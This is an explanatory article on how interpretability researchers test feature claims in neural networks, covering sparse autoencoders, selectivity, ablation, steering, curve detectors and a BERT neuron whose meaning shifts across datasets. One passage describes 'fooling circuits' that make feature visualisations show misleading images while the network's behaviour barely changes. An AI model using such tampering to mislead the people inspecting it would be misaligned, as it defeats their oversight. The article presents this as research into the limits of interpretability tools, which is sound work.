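# Testing claimed features in neural networks for selectivity, causal use and robustness

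## What a feature claim says and how it can be tested

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Many of its results are feature claims, which state that some part of a network stands for a concept, such as dogs, the French language or errors in computer code. If the claim is true, researchers can watch for the concept inside a running model, or suppress it. But a pattern that looks like such a part can also be an artefact of the method or the data, not something the network learned to compute. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the features extracted with sparse autoencoders, the field's standard tool, may be illusory or play no causal role.

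### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold, often zero. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form an activation vector. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

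Language models compute activation vectors for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most current models are transformers, whose layers all read from and add to one shared vector per token, called the residual stream.

A direction is a vector **v** in a layer's activation space, usually scaled to length one. The dot product **v**·**x**, found by multiplying the matching entries of **v** and **x** and adding the results, measures an activation **x** along that direction. A neuron is a direction with one entry equal to one and all the others zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers in which a function such as the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, because the coordinates of other activation spaces, such as the residual stream, are no different from any other set of directions.

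The simplest feature claims concern one neuron. They often fail because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction if it can tolerate some interference between concepts.

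For example, a plane can hold five concepts whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a threshold removes the small positive ones, leaving only the concept that is present. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent concept between them has a reading of 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse concepts, which are absent from most inputs and rarely occur together.

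Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks that have enough neurons for all their concepts, so their presence does not prove superposition.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider "any function of the input" and "a property that humans can understand", but prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For testing, it is better to use the word more cautiously, to mean a neuron, direction or learned unit that someone claims stands for a concept, since the claim may be wrong.

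### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that match no neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train on the activations of the network under study. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give its equations, which in lighter notation look like this for an activation vector **x** and a dictionary of *F* units:

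$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first line is the encoder. For each unit *i*, it measures **x** along a learned direction **e**ᵢ, adds a bias *b*ᵢ that acts as an adjustable threshold, and sets negative values to zero. The result *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation.

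The second line is the decoder. Each unit has a second learned direction, **d**ᵢ. The decoder multiplies each **d**ᵢ by its unit's activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector **c**. The output **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction of **x**. Researchers who refer to "the direction" of an SAE unit usually mean its decoder direction.

Training minimises the loss, given in the third line, averaged over a large collection of activation vectors. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active unit in proportion to its activation. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger λ yields fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the decoder's length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking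 all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Counting the active units would be a more direct penalty, but the count stays flat under small changes to the weights, so it provides no gradient for training. Some later designs, called top-*k* SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations for each input.

A unit of an SAE is called a latent. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call it a feature from the start, but "latent" is safer until someone has shown that the unit means something. Neither term of the loss depends on concepts or on what the network later does with **x**. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that many different sparse dictionaries can reach a similar loss. A low loss therefore does not show that the SAE has found the concepts the network uses.

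After a latent has been learned, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and writes a description, such as "French text". To check the description, a language model uses it to predict where the latent will fire in texts the model has not seen. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

### Three claims in one

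Suppose a researcher reports a latent for French text. The researcher is making a claim about response, that the latent fires on French and little else, and a claim about use, that the network uses the latent when it reads or writes French. The researcher usually also makes an unspoken claim about robustness, that both hold for kinds of French the researcher did not examine. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

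Templeton and colleagues test response and use separately. They ask whether the concept is reliably present when a latent is active, and then whether changing the latent's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Joshi and colleagues place such questions on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, such as "this latent fires on French". The middle rung holds the effects of interventions, such as "changing this latent makes French more likely, on average, over these prompts". The top rung holds counterfactuals, which say what would have happened on one particular input if the latent had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports.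 They attribute this to the field's loose vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

### Does the unit respond to the concept?

Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to the claimed concept than to everything else. For networks that sort inputs into classes, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measure it with the class selectivity index:

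$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, where the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, where it responds to only one class. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

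A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low on the index, a limitation Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. And because the index compares averages, a unit that fires on only a tenth of the dog pictures and on nothing else still scores a perfect 1.

Precision and recall bring out such misses. Fix a threshold above which the unit counts as firing, and sort the inputs into four groups: true positives (TP), where the concept is present and the unit fires; false positives (FP), where the unit fires without the concept; false negatives (FN), where the concept is present and the unit is silent; and true negatives (TN), where there is neither. Then

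$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of a unit's firings that occur when the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the unit fires. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

Many interpretability papers use "sensitivity" to mean recall, as medicine does. Several, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "specificity" to mean precision, but in medicine and statistics it means the true-negative rate, TN/(TN + FP), which is the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit does not activate. Precision and the true-negative rate can differ greatly when the concept is rare.

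Take a feature that fires on 95% of the texts that contain a concept and on 1% of the texts that do not, and let one text in 1,000 contain the concept. Among 100,000 texts the counts are these:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The recall is 95% and the true-negative rate is 99%, but only 95 of the 1,094 texts on which the feature fires contain the concept, so the precision is about 9%. About ten in eleven firings are false alarms because texts without the concept are so common that 1% of them outnumber 95% of the texts with it. To reach a precision of 90% at the same recall, the feature could fire on only about one in 9,500 of the texts without the concept. On a test set where half the texts contain the concept, the same feature would have a precision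 of 99%. A reported precision therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the concept was in the test data.

The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. The texts that activate a unit most strongly can reveal false alarms at high activations, but not misses, because they never include a text the unit missed. To measure recall, researchers need texts that contain the concept and were collected without using the unit's activations. Templeton and colleagues say they could not measure recall rigorously partly because such texts are hard to produce without bias.

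Researchers can also start from a concept and look for a corresponding direction by training a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. A linear probe amounts to a direction with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that any later layer uses it.

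### Does the network use the unit?

Testing whether the network uses a unit requires changing the unit and observing the output. Ablation removes the unit. For a neuron, this means holding its activation at a fixed value, commonly zero or its average over a dataset. For a direction **v** of length one, it means replacing **x** with **x** − (**v**·**x**)**v**, which removes only the component along **v**. Steering instead replaces **x** with **x** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. Researchers often steer with a latent by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen high or low value.

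Activation patching records part of a model's activation on one input and copies it into the model's run on another. Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", while "The old tower is in" leads to no particular city. If copying from the first run into the second makes "Paris" appear, the copied part was enough to produce it. One can also copy in the opposite direction and see whether "Paris" disappears. The copied part may be a whole vector, a neuron or only the component along one direction.

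Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. If a model still writes fluent French after the French latent is ablated, the latent was not necessary. Steering tests whether activating a unit is sufficient to bring the behaviour about. If adding the latent's direction while the model writes English makes it switch to French, the direction is sufficient under those conditions. Patching can test either, depending on which run supplies the copied activations.

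Successful steering does not imply that ablation will have an effect, or the reverse. A network may contain two units that can each produce French. Steering with either one then works, but ablating only one does nothing because the other still produces French. So a failed ablation does not show that the network doesn't use a unit. A unit that carries general grammar may also be necessary for French without being specific to it. Ablating that unit would damage English just as badly, so one must also measure the damage to other abilities.

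Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should state a falsifiable hypothesis before starting an experiment. "Curve neurons matter" is too vague to be falsified. A testable version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on images of round objects, and lowers it more for the more selective neurons. They also note that ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether a network has to learn such a neuron.

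Steering can push activations to values that ordinary inputs never produce, and a direction that controls the output there may play no part in the model's normal computation. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a successful steering direction a "control handle". They also distinguish an ablation's average effect, which a drop over many prompts can show, from the claim that a unit was necessary on one particular prompt. That claim is a counterfactual and depends on what one assumes stays fixed.

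### Do both hold on other data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to find a feature and the data used to test it or encountered when the feature is put to use. Holding out a random tenth of a dataset for testing does not create a shift, because the held-out data shares any peculiarities of the rest.

Different kinds of shift can expose different mistakes about the French latent. If all the French texts in the original data were parliamentary debates, a latent for parliamentary debate would look like a latent for French. Testing it on new topics, such as French recipes, would expose the mistake. New wording tests whether the latent responds only to a few common words like "le" and "est". If so, it will miss a French sentence that lacks them, which a paraphrase on the same topic can show. New formats keep the topic and, as far as possible, the words, but place the French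 in a table, a chat message or a comment inside computer code. A unit that depended on the layout of the original documents would not activate there.

Response and use both need retesting after a shift, since a latent may keep firing on French recipes while steering with it no longer has any effect. Precision needs to be measured again even if the unit behaves as before. In the worked example, the same feature's precision fell from 99% to 9% only because the concept became rarer.

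### Null baselines

All of these tests can give good-looking results even when there is no real feature. A null baseline repeats the same analysis in a setting where no real feature can exist, to show how good a result the method gives without one.

The usual controls for claims about response are a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and data with shuffled labels, in which the label "French" no longer depends on a text's language. They are needed partly because a search over many latents can find a good match by chance. If latents each fired at random on half of all texts, the chance that a given one fired on ten French texts and on none of ten English ones would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 2²⁵ latents, about 34 million, so a search through that many random latents would find about 32 that perfectly separated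 the French texts from the English ones. Real latents fire much less often, which changes the numbers, but chance always contributes to the best match from a long search.

Interventions need a baseline because almost any large enough change to a network's activations changes its output. An ablation can be compared with removing randomly chosen units, or random directions that carry about as much activation. Steering can be compared with adding random directions of the same length. If the random changes have the same effect on the behaviour, the result is no evidence about the chosen unit.

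A test on shifted data needs the same null comparison as a test on the original data, because a probe can work on new topics without having found anything general. If a probe trained on a random network's activations works just as well on the new topics, the two datasets probably share some surface cue, such as sentence length or a telltale word, and the shift was too small to test the claim.

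## Class-selective neurons and curve detectors in image networks

Research on image classifiers produced two well-known claims about single neurons. One is that neurons that respond mostly to one class of image, such as dogs, matter most to the classifier. The other is that certain neurons detect curves. Most of the networks behind both claims use designs from 2012 to 2016, so the results are dated, but they show that two claims about features can fare very differently when researchers test them.

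Nearly all of these networks are convolutional. A unit in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, which gives a grid of activations called a feature map. To compute a unit's selectivity, researchers average this grid into one number per image.

### Ablating selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues used their class selectivity index to test whether ablating a more selective unit does more harm. They studied a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how the loss on test images changed.

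On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less harm. That negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating the others.

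The index undervalues units that carry information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results. They also found that batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, made units less selective and networks more robust to losing them. They tested selectivity only for whole classes, which left open whether units selective for simpler features, such as curves, matter more.

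### Damage to single classes

Ablating a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network that they trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. When they ablated a unit that fires on beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

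Many units besides the bed unit mattered for particular classes. Ablating a unit that fires on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

These worst-class figures should be compared with a null baseline. With 200 test images per class, accuracy on each class is noisy, and the worst of 365 results will look bad even if the ablated unit has no special role in any class. Zhou and colleagues compared the units with random directions by randomly rotating the layer's activation space, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Ablating random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating units, so the units carry more class-specific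 information than arbitrary directions.

Ablating more selective units also led to larger losses for the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 38% of the units in two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. It was still wrong for most units, so knowing what a unit responds to is only a rough guide to what the network uses it for. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all.

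### Training networks to be more or less selective

Since ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn selective units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\bar{S}$$

Here 𝓛_class is the ordinary classification loss and S̄ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Because training minimises the loss, a positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α penalises it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, whose units must be selective for the network to classify anything.

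They trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. All three are convolutional networks. They trained each one 20 times per setting from different random starting points. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
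| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20 | divided by about 20 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like | divided by 5 | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | divided by 10 | fell by about 1 point |

A unit with a selectivity index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the average of the other classes. At 0.22, the ratio is about 1.6. So the ResNet18's units were only moderately selective on average even after ordinary training, and the network performed better when they were less selective.

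Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced the ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was down to about 25%. The effect depended on the sign of α, not just on adding a large term to the loss. At a strength of 2, accuracy was 6% higher when selectivity was penalised than when it was rewarded. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the reward had not caused the drop in accuracy by making units inactive on most images. These results show that extra selectivity is harmful, but not that the selectivity a network learns by itself is useless.

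A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving class information from single units onto directions that combine several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. Under a stronger penalty, even these directions were less selective on average, so the networks had not just moved their selectivity onto combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity hardly changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks can do without class-selective neurons, but weaker evidence that they can do without class-selective directions near the output.

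These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. One network may need its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, while another can learn to recognise them without one. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained AlexNet with half of the units in one layer switched off at random at each step. Class-specific information spread across that layer, and removing any one unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower than with ordinary training. The claim that class-selective neurons matter most is therefore wrong as a general rule, although some of them are needed for some classes in a given network.

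### The evidence for curve detectors

The claim about curves concerns ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) divide it into four parts: curves themselves make the neurons fire, not something that tends to appear with curves; the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no other meaningful function; and together they cover every orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list seven lines of evidence, each addressing a different way the claim could be wrong.

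**Feature visualisation** starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, it produces curves, even when it rewards variety among the images. The method is meant to rule out chance associations in the training photographs. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector.

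The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly don't show what causes its weaker activations. Cammarata therefore hand-labelled more than 800 images from the whole range of the neuron's activations, without seeing how strongly each one had activated it. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right orientation, so a second strong trigger is unlikely.

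The results for weak activations are less clear. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it were labelled as having no curve. When images are weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The neuron also seems to miss many curves, since most of the images labelled as curves activated it barely or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, and they decided not to publish a precision-recall curve. After looking at hundreds of images, Cammarata had trouble seeing faint curves, and a visualisation of what had activated the neuron revealed some he had missed. Labelling errors may well be part of the explanation, but a second person's labels would have been a more independent check than a visualisation made from the network's own activations.

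When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. The ten neurons therefore respond to rotated versions of the same shape, rather than being unrelated detectors that happen to produce similar visualisations.

A photograph of a curve also contains objects, textures and a background, any of which could be what activates the neurons. To remove these, the researchers drew curves on a computer, varying their orientation, curvature and colour. Some of the drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The researchers also drew corners to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with an edge in the right orientation. Corners activated the neurons less than curves did, and rounding the corners increased the activation. However, barely visible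 changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the response is less stable than the word "detector" suggests.

Researchers cannot test every image, so one they have not tried might still activate the neuron. They can also look for unknown triggers in the weights, because a neuron's activation before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that the curve neurons draw mainly on simpler curve detectors and line detectors. The strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are arranged in a curve. The researchers found no sign of a second trigger in the weights, though there were many small weights they could not explain. This is evidence against a strong alternative trigger, but there could still be a weak or rare one.

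**Use by later units.** The curve neurons feed into units that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, so they are unlikely to be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. Of the seven arguments, only this one bears directly on use, and it does not show that the network's answers depend on the curve neurons.

An explanation of a complicated set of weights can be neat and still leave out something important. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested its explanation of how curve detectors work by using it to set every weight in a small network by hand. The hand-set neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the original ones over a range of sizes and orientations, so the explanation contains enough to produce curve detection. The match may not hold for photographs, where small unexplained weights could matter more.

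### Feature visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisation turned out to be the weakest of the seven arguments. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can change how its visualisations look with almost no effect on its behaviour on photographs.

One of their methods uses what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. This is an easy distinction, because visualisations start as random noise and never look like photographs. With *k* standing for a very large number, the circuit amounts to this:

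$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE)$$

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C)$$

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term switches B off and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is switched off and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every ordinary test, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When the researchers added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

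Geirhos and colleagues also developed a method that needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at the far higher activation levels that visualisations produce. With this method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues ran visualisations of InceptionV1's output classes back through the unaltered network. If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the layers, a class's visualisation and its photographs produced activations about as different as those for photographs of two unrelated classes. The similarity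 rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such images can reveal. Suppose someone knows only which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint for any other image will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that visualisations of real neurons are usually misleading, but it does mean that they need support from other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

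### Why the claim about curves is better supported

None of this overturns the claim about curves. The check on InceptionV1 used visualisations of output classes, not of curve neurons. More importantly, several of the other arguments do not depend on feature visualisation. The researchers chose the size and angle of the drawn curves without optimising them to excite the neuron, and they set the weights of the hand-built detectors, which reproduce the response.

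The claim about curves is also weaker. It is mostly about what the neurons respond to, which Cammarata and colleagues tested in several ways. The claim about class-selective neurons is that their responses show they are important. Morcos and colleagues measured importance separately and found that this inference failed. Similar gaps between selectivity and causal effect appear in language models. The evidence for the curve detectors would not support a claim that InceptionV1 needs them to classify images, because none of the seven arguments includes a measurement of accuracy without them.

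In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos support their call for falsifiable hypotheses with examples of convincing results that turned out to be misleading. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. Some methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked convincing because people expect edges to matter.

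Leavitt and Morcos include *Zoom In* among works that base claims solely on visualisation or other qualitative properties. This is too harsh on the evidence for curve detectors, because the neurons' responses to synthetic drawings can be measured, and the prediction that corners should excite the neurons less than arcs could have proved false. But the criticism does apply to claims about the neurons' importance.

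They propose a test that would fill this gap by measuring accuracy on round objects after ablating curve neurons. They also offer a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions that combine many neurons. If so, ablating a curve-selective direction of this kind should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

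## A BERT neuron that meant different things in different datasets

Someone who named one of InceptionV1's curve neurons from its top examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly, would have chosen the wrong name. Researchers still usually rely on top examples to decide what a unit in a language model responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether an interpretation based on top examples holds when the sentences come from another dataset. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is old, but researchers describe SAE latents in much the same way today.

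### How the experiment worked

BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final layer's activation vector for that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this vector, which has 768 entries, for 624,712 sentences from four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
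| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

A neuron here is one of the 768 coordinates. In the stricter usage of Elhage and colleagues, such a coordinate is just a direction like any other. The experiment also included random directions in the same space.

For each neuron or random direction, the researchers ranked a dataset's sentences by activation and took the top ten. Two annotators then judged whether at least three of the ten shared a pattern, such as a topic, phrase or length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were seeing the top ten or a baseline of ten random sentences.

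| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Top examples clearly have more in common than random sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns covered about as many of the top ten sentences (6.9 on average for random directions and 6.8 for neurons). So a striking pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no reason to think the neuron is special. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions.

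### Neuron 221

The Quora questions that most activate neuron 221 include "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" and the same question about songs by Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seems to respond to song titles, or perhaps to this form of question.

In QNLI, the neuron's top examples include a sentence that begins "On 15 September 1940, known as the Battle of Britain Day", another about a new football stadium, and a third about a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen. All three open with a date, so in this dataset the neuron seems to respond to dates or historical events.

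The top examples from the novels suggest yet another interpretation. One is "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat and spoke into the receiver." In another, a character takes a document from a briefcase, and in a third, a character takes a business card from a pocket.

All three readings came from the same network, and only the sentences changed. A reader who already believed the song interpretation could even count the Queen newsletter as evidence for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in many other neurons, and an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that it also occurs earlier in the network.

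### How often a pattern carried over

The paper doesn't directly report how often a pattern found in one dataset held in another. The closest figure from the annotations is an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. If every set of ten had exactly one pattern, a neuron with a stable meaning would score 1 and a neuron with a different meaning in each dataset would score 4. Some sets had several patterns, so the average is only a rough guide.

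Bolukbasi and colleagues used word counts to get a better estimate. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation, then checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets. Between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend in any one dataset, compared with the 1.7% expected if the order of the five groups were random. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four.

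These figures also imply that between 22% and 47% of the trends in one dataset ran in the same direction in another, depending on the pair, compared with 11% to 15% if the datasets were unrelated. The rate was highest from QNLI to Wiki, which both come from Wikipedia. So an interpretation based on word frequencies in one dataset would usually have failed in another, though less often than expected by chance.

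About 1.6% of the pairs rose in all four datasets or fell in all four, compared with about 0.06% expected if the trends were unrelated. The words with the most steady trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which have little to do with song titles.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which sentences containing it become more common, from any starting point in activation space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset's sentences occupy. A local concept has no such direction, but sentences containing it lie close together, as sentences about mathematics might.

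A direction's top examples can make it seem to encode a local concept even when the two are unrelated. A neuron's activation fixes only one of 768 coordinates, so two sentences can activate it equally and still be far apart in the embedding space. Within one dataset, however, the sentences with the most extreme activations often come from the same cluster, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar.

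Geography has a similar example. Many of the easternmost towns in mainland France, which are in Alsace, have Germanic names, while many of the easternmost towns in mainland Spain, on the Catalan coast, are fishing ports. Each list has an obvious pattern, but "east" doesn't mean having a Germanic name or being a fishing port.

Top examples can also hide a real concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a dataset where each sentence contains just one. The top ten sentences might each show a different concept, and an annotator would see no pattern.

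### Testing the explanations

Their first explanation was that the datasets occupy different parts of activation space. A linear classifier accurately classified sentences by dataset from their activation vectors alone, and a two-dimensional map of the vectors showed a separate cluster for each dataset.

They tested the second explanation, that patterns come from local clusters, by measuring how similar the top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences come from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The difference was not significant at the 5% level for QNLI or Wiki taken separately.

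Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. This conclusion is too strong, because both scores are close to zero. They acknowledge that a high overlap could also come from a global concept, but a global concept cannot explain a pattern that changes with the dataset.

They also checked whether a few odd sentences were responsible for the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. But the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%.

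The last explanation was annotator error. Some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others, so some of the 2.5 patterns per neuron may be imagined. But this cannot easily explain the gap between top examples and random sentences, because the annotators did not know which they were reading.

### Checks on an interpretation

**Sampling the whole activation range.** If neuron 221 tracks songs, questions about songs should become steadily more common as its activation rises. If its top examples merely come from one cluster, such questions may be common at the highest activations but show no trend at lower ones. Cammarata hand-labelled images from across the whole activation range of a curve neuron, and Templeton and colleagues scored texts from across the range for features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

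*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that does this without a written description. A language model receives four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to identify the one that does not. All four activating texts come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the activation range, so a latent that is interpretable only at its highest activations should score poorly overall.

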